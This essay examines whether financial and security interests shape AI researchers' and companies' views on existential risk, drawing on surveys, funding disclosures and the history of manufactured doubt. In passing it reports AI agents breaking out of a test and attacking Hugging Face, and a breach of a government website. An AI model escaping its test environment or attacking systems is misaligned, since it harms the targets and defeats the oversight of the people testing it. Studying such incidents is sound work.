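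Some people don't fit the table. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade works for the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he calls arguments about AI doomsday "sci-fi" and says they help frontier developers recruit. His tie to OpenAI could give him a reason to play down the danger, but he contradicts OpenAI's own leaders.

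Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, which he calls absurdly high. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed him and 21 other current and former employees of frontier developers. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, his colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Palisade found the employees through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to be filmed, so the interviews can't show how common their views are.

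Some people who warn about AI danger have left AI companies and no longer depend on them for a salary. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). But employees such as Coxon left because they were already worried, so the views of former employees don't settle whether a salary affects beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about the danger before and after they changed jobs for unrelated reasons.

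### What researchers say in surveys

The table of names can't show how often interests and views go together, because the examples were chosen to fill every cell. Surveys cover far more people. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals to take the survey that Alexander cites. About 10% replied, and 1,580 researchers remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026.

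AI Impacts asked respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts also asked two differently worded versions of the question. Across all three, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

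*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median then doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. Medians can jump when many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so opinion may have changed less than the medians suggest.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict something so uncertain. In summer 2024 they asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control.

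That result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day. An open question misses any concern that comes second on someone's list. People asked for a probability, however, may give one even if they had never thought about the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticized the wording of the 2023 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the method's soundness.

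Both surveys took place well before the incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what may be the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The table compares the main results.

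| Question | Survey | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Should there be more AI safety research? | AI Impacts, 2024 | 72% wanted more or much more |
| How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | AI Impacts, 2024 | 51% said at least 10%, 49% said less |
| Which pace of AI development would make you most optimistic? | AI Impacts, 2024 | 34% faster, 29% the current pace, 34% slower |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 11% malicious use, 3% existential risk |
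| Could self-improving AI be a major risk to humanity within five years? | Cybernews, 2026 | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, 8% not at all |
| What will AI's long-term effect on humanity be? | Cybernews, 2026 | 49% good, 29% bad |

Researchers agree most about the need for more safety research. Many think the chance of catastrophe is too high to ignore, but they disagree about how high it is. In 2024 they disagreed even more about how fast AI should progress, with as many wanting faster progress as slower.

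Other surveys can seem to match these results while measuring something else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, and they judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the definition of catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which are far less severe than extinction.

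Wording can also change the answers by decades. The AI Impacts respondents gave a median date of 2042 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in earlier results. Commercial interest can't explain why researchers in the same survey gave such different dates. Many of them probably have no settled opinion, which is a kind of honest uncertainty.

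Survey results also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. *AI Risk Skepticism* criticises general surveys because most AI researchers are not experts in AI safety. But people who choose to specialise in safety are also more likely to have been worried before they started.

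### Do company researchers answer differently?

If self-interest strongly affected researchers' beliefs, those in companies should be less worried about AI than those in universities. The AI Impacts survey is poorly suited to checking this. By its own account, it probably includes too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less in the conferences and journals it recruited from.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers in companies with those at universities and research organisations. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI risks, and none of them named AI's environmental effects as their main worry, compared with 2% of the other group. Both results fit the idea that people's interests affect their beliefs. But company researchers were also more likely to name hype (7%, compared with 4%) or jobs (9%, compared with 7%) as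 their main worry, and their employers would probably prefer them not to worry about either.

Researchers' expectations about the technology made a bigger difference to their answers. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 2% worried most about hype and 5% about existential risk or alignment. Among those who did not, the figures were 10% and 1%. Working for a company could make someone expect faster progress, so the survey can't completely separate interests from technical opinions.

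Some of the disagreement over existential risk is about what misbehaviour in today's AI systems implies for later ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this unclear, and asking more researchers won't settle it, because none of them has seen the later systems.

### The four marks of manufactured doubt

The disputes over tobacco, lead, fossil fuels and CFCs suggested four signs of manufactured doubt. The first, private knowledge that contradicts public statements, is the hardest to establish for AI. The best evidence for it is Coxon's claim that senior people who sound measured in the press are frightened in private. But the heads of three frontier developers have publicly warned of extinction, which is evidence against it. A company could still be hiding what it knows about a particular model. To find out, investigators would need to compare its emails and board papers from the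 weeks around that model's release with what it told customers and regulators.

Outsiders can more easily see when someone demands stronger proof as evidence arrives. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 complained that the dangers were hypothetical. By the time Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company. But the attack killed nobody, so someone who had asked for evidence of mass casualties could remain unconvinced without changing their standard. Others changed their minds as the evidence grew. OpenAI supported new state laws after the attack, and academics who had asked for more evidence in 2024 later accepted that predictions and simulations count as evidence.

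Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is very demanding, since nobody can have past data on a catastrophe that has never happened. But they stated it openly in 2024, and holding to a strict standard is different from raising it whenever someone meets it. If a lobbyist chose a standard because no evidence could meet it, only internal strategy documents would reveal that motive.

There is more evidence of selective publication. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before choosing what to release, and OpenAI's September 2026 reports on misalignment left out a breach of a government website that OpenAI already knew about. Casper and colleagues point out that developers commonly shared their code, models and methods before 2020 but have since become much more selective. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also published incidents that embarrassed them, and OpenAI warned readers that its reports were incomplete.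 Investigators would need a full list of each developer's tests and incidents, with the reasons for withholding any of them, to distinguish a plan to mislead from caution or disorganisation.

Hidden funding has also appeared in debates about AI. Five of the 17 researchers who called for evidence-based policy in 2024 didn't list their company positions, though those positions were already public. Build American AI can advertise without naming its donors, but federal records name the largest donors to Leading the Future. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5. Nobody has uncovered an AI equivalent of the tobacco industry's research council, whose sponsors secretly directed its work. Contracts between developers and outside researchers would show whether a sponsor had chosen the questions or could block publication.

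Selective publication is therefore the best supported of the four marks for AI, and a contradiction between private knowledge and public statements is the least supported. This ranking may partly reflect which documents outsiders have seen, since the most incriminating tobacco industry documents took decades to become public.

### Do interests change beliefs or decisions?

Commercial and security interests could prevent action by distorting what scientists believe, or by making companies and governments less willing to act on those beliefs. Suppose scientists with no stake would put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and a government with no stake would act on any risk above 5%. If industry money led scientists to say 3%, that government would not act. Independent research could correct the estimate. But if scientists still said 10% and officials worried about China would act only above 15%,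 independent research confirming the 10% figure would not lead them to act. An agreement with China might, because it would lower their threshold.

| | Interests mainly distort scientists' beliefs | Interests mainly separate beliefs from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Those with industry ties see less danger than similar colleagues without them | Those with and without industry ties largely agree |
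| Companies and governments | They act on what scientists tell them, but scientists understate the danger | They accept much of the evidence but resist costly action |
| What would count against it | Scientists who don't know who funded a study judge the danger much as its authors did | Decision-makers with nothing to lose are just as slow to act on the same evidence |

The evidence for distorted beliefs is limited. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much, but several safety researchers at frontier developers, including Hubinger and Nanda, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Company leaders tend to expect more powerful AI than outside experts do. Most forecasts from Murphy and colleagues' panel fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. If self-interest has affected the leaders' forecasts, it may have led them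 to exaggerate what their products will be able to do.

There is better evidence of a gap between beliefs and decisions. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 after their leaders had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, although its chief executive wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research, yet in a sample week Anthropic used only about 6% of its research computing for safety.

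Self-interest explains only part of that gap. Companies may reasonably fear that less careful rivals would overtake them if they slowed down. Researchers with little money at stake can also see a serious danger without wanting to slow down. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, but only 34% said a slower pace would make them most optimistic. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% saw that much risk without preferring a slower pace. So a government that refused to slow AI down in 2024 was not defying a scientific consensus.

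Interests probably affect decisions more than scientists' private beliefs. Comparing countries with the same evidence but different stakes would help test this. The conclusion would be weaker if governments without AI companies to protect were no more willing than other governments to restrict dangerous models, although they might also do nothing because they had little power over the developers.

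Self-interest could still distort beliefs more than these comparisons suggest. If companies influence which questions the whole field studies, researchers in companies and universities may overlook the same dangers. A survey comparing the two groups would then find little difference, even though both had been misled by the companies' interests.

### What happens as evidence improves

How much of the disagreement is honest also depends on the question. The victim, the developer and outside investigators agree that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Someone who denies that AI agents can do this can't cite a lack of evidence. It is still uncertain whether more capable agents will permanently disempower humanity, and researchers would probably disagree widely about it even if nobody had a stake in the answer.

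Better evidence should reduce disagreement but increase the share of it that is due to interest. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators doubt that a certain type of AI system is dangerous, and 30 of them would doubt it even if nobody had a stake. Interest then accounts for ten of the 40, or a quarter. After several independent laboratories confirm the danger, only 13 still doubt it, five of whom would doubt it even if nobody had a stake. Interest now accounts for eight of the 13, or about 62%, so it has become the main reason for the remaining doubt even though it sways fewer legislators than before. Something similar happened with smoking after 1964, when most scientists had accepted the evidence and the cigarette companies had not.

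Stronger evidence can also give a company more reason to dispute it, if accepting it would mean withdrawing a model from sale.
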